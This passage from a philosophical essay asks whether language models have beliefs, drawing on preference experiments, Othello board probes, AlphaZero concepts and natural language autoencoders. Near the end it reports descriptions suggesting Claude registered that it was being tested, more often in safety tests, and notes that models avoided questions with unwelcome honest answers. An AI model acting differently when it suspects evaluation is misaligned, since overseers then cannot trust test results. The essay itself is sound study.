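Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), divide the question in a similar way. They think questions about what a system represents primarily concern the network, and questions about how it is disposed to act concern the chatbot built on it. The distinction also affects how we interpret experiments. As Koťátko explains, developers usually have a model choose at random among several likely continuations, so it can answer the same question differently at different times. If it names blue as its favourite colour in six fresh conversations and green in four, the network has a tendency towards blue. The different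 answers do not reflect a change of mind, and there may be no further fact about which colour it prefers.

### From answering a question to having a belief

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that language models have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. They begin with descriptions that hardly anyone disputes in everyday life, such as that ChatGPT answered a question or suggested a restaurant. They then argue that answering a question implies knowing something, knowing it implies believing it, and acting implies intending, so anyone who accepts the everyday descriptions is on the way to accepting that ChatGPT has a whole mind.

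The argument is only as strong as its premise that chatbots answer questions. We also say that a railway timetable answered our question, and nobody infers that it believes anything. Cappelen and Dever deny that we are speaking loosely about chatbots, and a chatbot, unlike a timetable, can take into account that I am asking about a Sunday and suggest the bus. Still, a sceptic who doubts that a chatbot has beliefs can also doubt that it answers questions in the sense that implies belief.

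Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet the conditions set by existing theories of the mind. They find good evidence that models represent the world. In one experiment, other researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could tell from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But beliefs and desires also require steady dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these inconclusive. The plans that models make in games are suggestive, but it is unclear whether the models' output is stable enough to be best explained by goals.

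*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) places the burden of proof on those who deny that chatbots have minds. If a pen-friend seems to have a coherent view of the world and an interest in the conversation, we reasonably assume she has a mind until we find a reason not to. Grzankowski and colleagues think we should treat chatbots the same way, and they examine two arguments for making an exception.

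One objection is that models fail when we change a task slightly. A student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests, but no better than chance on everyone else's, has probably not learnt arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about the Bible. Some early language models made the same mistake.

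The other argument is that a model's training explains its behaviour without mentioning a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues don't think this settles the matter either. They conclude that we may attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to chatbots, provided we understand these in an undemanding way, but should be much more careful about conscious experience. This seems a reasonable starting point. Whether we should keep attributing these states then depends on what we find when we look for reasons to stop.

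### Newly coined names

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) first defends the view that a language model is like a library and has no beliefs, before raising the problem of names that a model invents. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this view can explain why most novel sentences are meaningful. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a photocopier, the copy is still about Shakespeare. If a program replaces Shakespeare's name with another from its records and prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because the program has preserved the structure that a human author gave it. But a program that picked single words at random might produce a sentence about Shakespeare by luck, and Lederman and Mahowald compare the result to sand blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence.

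The library view cannot explain invented names this way. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the puzzle disappears if the model intended to name something, and that an interpretationist can attribute that intention to it without supposing that it is conscious or even intelligent.

The intentions might instead come from a chatbot's designers. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler describes an automatic email from his bank addressed to "Samuel". He and his son are both named Samuel, and he imagines that they share an email account. The email refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. Wheeler argues that the names a chatbot uses refer in a similar way, because its designers intended it to give true and relevant answers and succeeded. On his view, the names used by an accidental duplicate of the chatbot, produced in a swamp, would refer to nothing.

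This might cover new names too. A thermostat can correctly display a temperature its designer never thought of, and a chatbot's designers presumably wanted it to label the parts of a drawing. If so, new names are weaker evidence of beliefs than they seem. But a thermostat does one thing, and a chatbot's designers can't have had a view about most of what it does with names. When it calls a variable "old_total" to avoid confusing it with another forty lines later, attributing a purpose to the chatbot explains more than attributing one to its designers.

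*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the opposite conclusion. It holds that words have meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions, though these may be implicit, so the speaker need not be able to describe them. A young child can then meet the requirement more easily, but it is also harder to say what a chatbot lacks if it reliably keeps two variables apart.

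Intentions are central to Davidson's account of Mrs Malaprop. Koťátko asks how much of this kind of conversation with a model we could describe using only terms such as "activating available information" and "choosing a likely continuation", without mentioning intentions. Suppose I tell a chatbot that my doctor has put me on a strict diatribe. It will probably give me advice about food. We can say that it chose a continuation that suits "diet" better than "diatribe", and that description seems to leave nothing out.

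Koťátko then asks the same question about people. Much of our talk is also habitual, and a person at a party may make suitable remarks all evening without intending anything by most of them. Speakers cannot do without intentions when habit fails. He imagines a Czech and a German who share a cell in São Paulo and have to agree on a plan. Neither speaks the other's language, and both know only a few words of Portuguese. They have to build each sentence from words they think the other might know, and fill the gaps with gestures. An interpreter looking for intentions in a language model would do well to put it in a similar position.

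### Do a model's choices fit together?

Davidson's interpreter expects a speaker to be largely consistent, and several recent experiments have tested whether language models are. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 20 models 900 pairs of questions. The model had to answer whichever question it chose from each pair, so its choice had a consequence.

A chooser is inconsistent if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choices made by coin toss would form a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three options. Wang and colleagues found that cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. Part of the reason is that some models tended to choose an option based on whether it came first or second. Because the researchers shuffled the order, a model that always took the first option would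 produce cycles as often as a coin toss. Without the six models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60. In a similar experiment with tasks from various occupations, leaving out seven such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

The models also shared many preferences. They preferred abstract, reflective questions like the ones they wrote about when free to write anything. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was dull, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't like. The estimates imply that, other things being equal, a model would choose such a question over a harmless one only about one time in seven.

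An interpreter would naturally call these likes and dislikes. But Wang and colleagues also mention work by Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to improve models' work by offering them what they preferred, and found no reliable effect. If a man said he loved opera but wouldn't cross the road for a free ticket, we would wonder what he meant.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used a method close to the one Davidson adapted from Ramsey. They asked models how likely it was that a patient had a certain disease, and separately asked them to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. From the two answers, they could work out how much weight each model gave to avoiding each kind of mistake.

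Leaving aside the option to defer, suppose a model diagnoses the disease whenever it gives it a probability above 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, the patient is four times as likely to be healthy as ill, so switching there treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. If the model's stated ratio is only two to one, the threshold should have been 33 per cent.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two settings and two other models on four medical problems. The models' decisions were substantially, but not completely, consistent. But all of them had trouble describing the trade-off that best explained their decisions, and adopting a different one when told to. The first difficulty may not be very damaging, since a doctor who treats patients at a 20 per cent risk of disease might also be unable to say that she counts a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.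 The second is more worrying, because a person who understands "Missing a case is ten times worse" should be able to act on it.

Other results are less favourable. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies when models put prices on things, and warns that the answers may depend arbitrarily on how someone asks. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Rozen and colleagues that whether a model seemed to have coherent values depended strongly on the method of asking. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others.

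*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* acknowledges that people are inconsistent about prices too, so the useful comparison would ask people and models the same questions. Most of these models seem to be near the minimum consistency that charity requires. The best systems of late 2026 are more capable than any that Wang and colleagues tested, and if the trend continues, they should exceed that minimum.

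### Does charity mislead us about machines?

The principle of charity could have failed with Kurt. If his sounds had meant nothing, his interpreter would soon have been unable to read them as consistent and mostly true. But developers train a language model to write what consistent and well-informed people would write, so a charitable interpreter will be able to read its output that way on most subjects, whether or not the model believes anything.

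*AI and World Models* (2026) says that people instinctively attribute beliefs and feelings to anything that converses with them, and that they are wrong to do so with language models, which have no beliefs inside. An interpretationist can reply that nobody discovers a friend's beliefs by looking inside her either. But the worry about mistaken attribution remains even if we look only at what a system says, because we should expect fluent, sensible answers both from a system with beliefs and from a good imitation of one.

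Suppose an interpreter thinks a language model is equally likely to have beliefs or to only imitate a system that has them, and that either kind of system would answer an ordinary question sensibly 95 times in 100. A thousand sensible answers should then leave her estimate unchanged. But suppose she finds a kind of task that a system with beliefs would manage four times in five and an imitation only once in five. If the model succeeds in four of five such tasks, the odds that it has beliefs rise from even to 64 to 1.

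The interpreter should therefore look for tasks in which human writing gives the model little help. She could tell it that, for this project only, "Tuesday" means the day after the software is released, and see whether it books a Tuesday meeting for the right day twenty steps later. She could also change a file without telling it, and see whether it notices and revises its plan. Success would show that it can retain new information and act on it, which is much of what we use beliefs to explain.

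The dislike of dull tasks is a less certain case. Wang and colleagues argue that developers had no reason to train it, since customers want dull work done. But people have written complaints about dull work for centuries, and a character based on their writing might avoid it too. Wang and colleagues couldn't compare the models with versions from before their later training, so they couldn't tell where the dislike came from. Its origin may not matter to an interpretationist. A girl who learnt to hate spinach by copying her brother does hate it, as long as she still refuses it when he is out.

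Ned Block described a machine that would justify the worry. As Millière and Buckner recall, it holds intelligent conversations by looking up whatever people say to it in a gigantic table and printing the reply it finds there. An interpreter could always apply the principle of charity to this machine successfully, yet most people feel that it believes nothing. If they are right, being interpretable isn't enough for having beliefs.

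Nobody could build the table, because even with only ten sensible ways to continue after each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible exchanges a hundred words long, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorise some passages but have a limited capacity to do so, and that they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A model must therefore work out most of its replies by some more compact method. This doesn't prove that the method involves beliefs, but it does mean that an interpreter applying the principle of charity has something to explain besides a very long list.

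### Thoughts that only a machine could have

Charity could also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a strange mind look too much like ours. Cappelen and Dever end by speculating that language models may have thoughts whose contents lie outside human conceptual schemes. The media theorist M. Beatrice Fazi goes further, arguing that a language model builds a world of its own, which doesn't refer to ours.

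In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson replies to Fazi with Davidson's argument against wholly different conceptual schemes. If we can't make sense of a difference between the world and a world that belongs only to the machine, we should say that a model's words concern the same objects as ours, however imperfectly. The argument is convincing for most of what models write. For example, when a model books a seat on a flight from Turin, the passenger goes to the same airport the model mentioned.

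Davidson's argument is much weaker against a few unfamiliar concepts among many shared ones. A model might apply the word "formal" to nearly everything we call formal, and also to certain recipes. A charitable interpreter would treat the recipes as mistakes. If the same kind of recipe kept turning up, she might suspect the model was picking out something we have no word for, as the talking dog did with its lamp-posts. She could collect more recipes and try to guess what they had in common. She couldn't look inside the model, because Davidson allowed his interpreter only behaviour as evidence, as Chalmers notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

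## Can examining a machine's internal workings replace a shared background?

An explorer can watch and listen to strangers, but she can't see what goes on in their heads. Engineers who run a language model can read every number in it, record how the numbers change, and alter any of them to see what happens. This gives them far more evidence than Davidson allowed his interpreter, and it might make up for a lack of shared background.

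Examining a machine's internal workings doesn't automatically replace a shared background. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman, Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system has given her a credit score of 550. The bank lets her watch the calculation. She points to one of the system's artificial neurons, which has just produced the number 13,483, and asks what that number means, but nobody can tell her.

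### Lewis's complete facts about Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl. She knows how each particle of his body moves, what has happened to him in the past, and what would happen in other circumstances. From these facts she must work out what he believes and wants, and what his sentences mean.

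Lewis was asking how physical facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means, not how someone could work this out in practice. He thought they do so through general principles about persons, and proposed six. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter should attribute to Karl even the mistakes she would have made with his evidence and training. She must also find beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it when there is no lion, and should think other speakers want the same. The remaining principles require that his language have fairly simple rules, that his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, and that a belief stay the same whether we put it in his words or ours.

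Lewis thought Davidson had paid too much attention to the sentences a speaker holds true. He preferred to start by working out the speaker's beliefs and desires from everything the speaker does and perceives, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour. He would then work out what the speaker's words mean.

Lewis took all six principles from common sense and deliberately excluded specialist science. He thought that common sense defines what beliefs and desires are, so anyone who used different principles would be describing something else. His interpreter therefore needs to know what people in general are like, as well as where Karl's particles are. She couldn't infer what people are like from the particles, though she could perhaps learn it without being a person.

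Lewis claimed only that the principles fit nearly all human beings, and they may fit a machine badly. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) also admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since there are others of Karl's kind. It is hard to say what a chatbot's kind is, because we could compare it with other conversations run on the same network, with other networks, or with the people whose writing it learnt from.

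### Chalmers's log of thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers adapts Lewis's project to AI. His interpreter starts from computational facts, such as a network's structure, weights, activity and history, and from any relevant facts about its surroundings. We can know nearly all the computational facts about a real system, but nobody could know every physical fact about Karl.

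Chalmers wants a program that would turn these facts into a running log of a system's thoughts. The log of a chess program might record that its goal is to win, that it assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and that it adopts that move as a goal. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, he lets the log include "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat could have.

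A list of active concepts would not be enough to show what a system is thinking. Chalmers points out that if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A log of the system's thoughts must also show whether it believes something, wants it or is only supposing it.

Chalmers draws on two common ideas about what makes an internal state represent something, such as cats. One is that the state carries information about cats because it regularly occurs when cats are present. The other is that the system uses the state in ways appropriate to cats, such as answering questions about them. He reviews four methods of finding such states.

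Causal tracing is a way to find the part of a network that matters most to one fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how a language model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the activity produced by the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. Researchers could alter a middle layer of the network to make the model answer "Rome" instead, and even advise people to fly there to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", the altered model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could have completed either sentence. The method also covers only one fact at a time, and only facts that somebody has thought to test.

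In probing, researchers train a small program, the probe, to predict something about the world from a network's internal activity. To train it, they need to know the right answers, which are easy to get in a board game but difficult in ordinary conversation. Chalmers adds that it is unclear how to extend the method from beliefs to goals.

Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activity as a much longer list of units, very few of which are active at once. In a 2024 study of a version of Claude, the largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with about a hundred active at a time. One unit responded especially to the Golden Gate Bridge, but also to other bridges. When researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the Golden Gate Bridge obsessively. Researchers can find units like this without choosing the topics beforehand, but the units correspond better to concepts than to whole thoughts.

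The last method is to read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. This reasoning is already in sentences, but it often leaves out or misstates what led to the answer.

### A board inside a network

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a story to explain the Othello experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein cited. You and a friend play the board game Othello by an open window, calling out your moves. A bird outside starts calling out moves too, and nearly all of them are legal. You then find that it has laid out two kinds of seed in a grid that matches the position on your board. The bird stands for the network. The experiment resembles Wittgenstein's chess in yells and stamps, except that we can look inside the network.

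In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of his own flips them to his colour. One move can change several squares, but a list of moves doesn't show these changes. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a network to predict legal moves from such lists without giving it the rules or showing it a board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested the network on 58,992 positions, and it predicted a legal move in all but 34.

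Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted numbers, were right 76 to 79 per cent of the time, and more flexible probes were right 88 to 98 per cent of the time. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a flexible probe computes the board's state itself, in which case the network might not represent it.

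Neel Nanda and colleagues found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes succeeded after all when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. The difference matters because a disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and which player is about to move.

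| Player about to move | Disc belongs to | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | that player ("mine") | black |
| Black | the opponent ("yours") | white |
| White | that player ("mine") | white |
| White | the opponent ("yours") | black |

Suppose the network separately records whose turn it is and whether a disc is "mine" or "yours". A linear probe gives each of these facts a score and adds the two scores. Together, the two rows with black discs contain one turn for Black, one turn for White, one "mine" and one "yours", and so do the two rows with white discs. Both pairs of rows therefore have the same total whatever scores the probe uses, so it can't score both black discs above both white ones.

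The researchers first described the board as a spectator sees it. The network had to predict moves for each player in turn, and the same pattern of "mine" and "yours" makes a move legal for either one.

Li and colleagues also altered the network's activity so that the probe read one square differently, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by changing whether the probe read a square as "mine" or "yours". So the network uses the information in this activity to predict moves. Nobody could get this result from the kitchen noises that a listener matched with chess moves afterwards.

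Even an accurate probe might not show much if most of the board could be guessed from the moves alone. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compares the probes with guesses that use where and when players placed discs but ignore every flip. The evidence for an internal board was strongest when discs were labelled "mine" and "yours".

Later researchers found similar results in other networks and in chess. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and report recovering the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy by a method that, like vec2vec, needs no labelled examples. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) uses a linear probe to sort each square into one of 13 states: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model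 Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes for chess also needed pieces to be labelled "mine" and "yours". Its own probe scored 0.99 out of 1, and 0.98 when the researchers left out blank squares and the initial position, which are easier to guess.

### Rules of thumb

A network could get most squares right without having a coherent picture of the board. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the Othello network relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together usually give the right position. One rule might cover only what happens to two particular squares after a move beside them.

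In Othello, two different lists of moves can lead to the same position, and someone who relied on the board would treat them alike. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether networks do the same. It trains them further on small new tasks and examines how they extend what they have learnt. Networks that almost always made legal Othello moves did not rely on the board in the new tasks.

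*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests networks more aggressively, by playing them against opponents designed to lead them into mistakes. The games started from 1,000 different ten-move openings. Against most of the networks, at least one opponent succeeded nearly every time.

These results are evidence against a complete and reliable internal board, but they don't overturn the earlier experiments. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to find legal moves, and a collection of local rules could do both. People who play blindfold chess also lose track of pieces, especially if an opponent tries to confuse them, but we would still say they had some idea of the position. If Chalmers's log recorded that the network believes a disc on c4 is "mine", though, a reader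 might expect the network to use that belief in a new task, and it might not.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Li and colleagues knew what a board was before they looked for one, but finding an idea that no human has had is harder. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished experts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think that AlphaGo may have based the move on a general concept that people still don't understand.

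In 2025, Lisa Schut and her colleagues published a search for unfamiliar ideas in the chess program AlphaZero. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They discarded patterns that they could explain equally well using human games or AlphaZero's own. They also tested whether they could teach each remaining pattern to an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked it, using positions in which the pattern was prominent.

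Four grandmasters who had won world championship titles then tried to solve puzzles based on the patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first. The size of the improvement varied a good deal, and there were too few puzzles to measure it precisely. Practice may also have helped. The study doesn't show whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

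Even so, people seem to have learnt something from a program's internal states that they had not learnt from human chess. They learnt it much as Wittgenstein's pupils learn a series, by seeing examples and then continuing to new cases. They didn't need to share AlphaZero's way of living, if it has one, but they already shared chess with it, including the aim of checkmate. Schut and her colleagues also kept only ideas that another player could learn, so their success doesn't show whether AlphaZero has ideas that no grandmaster could grasp.

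### New words for a machine's concepts

Chess players have words such as "fork" and "pin" for ideas they often need to discuss. Hewitt and colleagues argue that we will need new words for machines' concepts too. For example, researchers found a unit, called the "sentiment neuron", whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. If we call what it responds to "sentiment", we may assume it matches our own idea. A new word would remind us to find out where the two differ.

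Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary English might work, but they ask us to imagine having to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. Without a word for it, we could hardly go on to talk about houseboats and courthouses.

To try out the idea, they added new words to Gemma, a language model made by Google. They showed it requests containing a new word, each paired with a preferred and a rejected response, and adjusted only the numbers that represented that word.

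Researchers intended a new word to mean keeping to a requested length. Gemma never met the length limits they tested when they asked in ordinary English, but it met them much more often when the request contained the new word.

Another new word was used to request variety. In one test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Ten random guesses would include the right number about 69 per cent of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after a hundred guesses its chance of finding the number was only about 20 per cent. The word made its guesses much more varied.

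These two words taught a machine human concepts. To learn a concept from the machine instead, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own responses out of five and trained a word for whatever distinguished the best from the worst. When asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma scored its answers 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite. When asked for a tiramisu recipe of the opposite kind, it refused on safety grounds. Gemma often gave its lowest scores to refusals.

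The difference is small, and the experimenters still had to read the responses to find out what the word meant. But this is a sensible way to begin, just as it was sensible for Evans-Pritchard to keep Zande words such as *benge*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for concepts based on how AI systems are organised, because human terms can suggest capacities that the systems lack.

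### Internal states in plain English

Other researchers have tried to translate internal states into the words we already have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews methods that use language models to describe a network's activity without first breaking it into parts. Some of these models, called activation oracles, answer questions about another model's internal states. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), examining internal states can reveal things that a model's own words do not. Earlier researchers could predict from a model's internal states whether an answer was correct, but they could learn almost nothing about this from the confidence it expressed in writing.

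Training an oracle requires examples in which researchers already know what the internal states contain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't need such examples. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives the numbers from a single point in the network and writes a description in English. The other reads only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that help the second. The recovered numbers scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

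In one test, Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, the description of its internal state mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, changed related words to match, and converted both versions back into numbers. They then added the difference between the two to Claude's internal state. About half the time, Claude ended the line with a word other than "rabbit", most often "mouse" or "house".

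The descriptions also helped researchers find a fault in Claude's training data. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and descriptions of its internal states kept mentioning Russian before anything in the conversation seemed to call for it. The researchers suspected the training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

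But the descriptions often include invented details. When Claude processed a text about Korean royal records, the description named a historical work that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since reduced the number of false claims. They also found that the descriptions improved on every test early in training, but longer training could make them worse on some.

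Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an internal state without explaining what it does. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. If a model is working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, only the first phrase helps us follow its reasoning, but either might let the second copy of the model recover the numbers that make up the internal state. A false explanation could also let it do this if the wording were close enough.

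The method also relies on a shared background. A model can describe its own internal states better than another model can, and some researchers have taken this for a kind of introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives the simpler explanation that the model already uses the internal code it is describing, whereas a different model would first have to learn it. Two copies of Claude have much more in common with each other than with the engineer who reads the English description.

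### Who chooses the labels?

The English in these descriptions comes from people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, then penalised descriptions that strayed too far from that style. Without such measures, nothing in the method would keep the descriptions readable. Li and colleagues likewise chose to look for discs on squares. One could therefore object that anyone who names an internal state is already relying on a human background.

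The Othello network's tokens are linked to squares by a convention, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats as one of the "bridge principles" between the network and the game. If we rotated the board 180 degrees and renamed the squares, so that a1 became h8, every legal game would still be legal and the probes would be just as accurate, so nothing in the network determines which corner is a1.

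This freedom is harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, because both sets of names lead to the same predictions. But we can't rename squares as we please. If we swapped only the names a1 and d3, we would predict the wrong moves when we altered the network's activity for either square.

Researchers can check other labels in the same way. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked a version of Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When Lindsey's team replaced activity they had labelled "Texas" with activity they had labelled "California", Claude answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". People chose both labels, but choosing them couldn't have changed Claude's answer.

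Some labels fail such checks. Millière and Buckner describe probes that had learnt to separate true statements from false ones, but did worse than chance when researchers tested them on the negations of the same statements. The probes may have been responding to something like simple, positive, encyclopedia-style sentences. The researchers found the failure only because they thought to try negations.

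A label can also pass every check so far and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions suggesting that Claude believed it was being tested. These descriptions were more common in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the state merely registered artificial-looking messages. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could try a realistic conversation in which the user mentions that it is a test.

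An intervention can therefore decide between two labels that predict different results, whoever thought of them. But someone has to think of the labels first, and people most easily think of things they already have words for. In the study with 34 million units, researchers could interpret just under half. Some of the rest may mean nothing, and others may respond to something people have never had a reason to notice.
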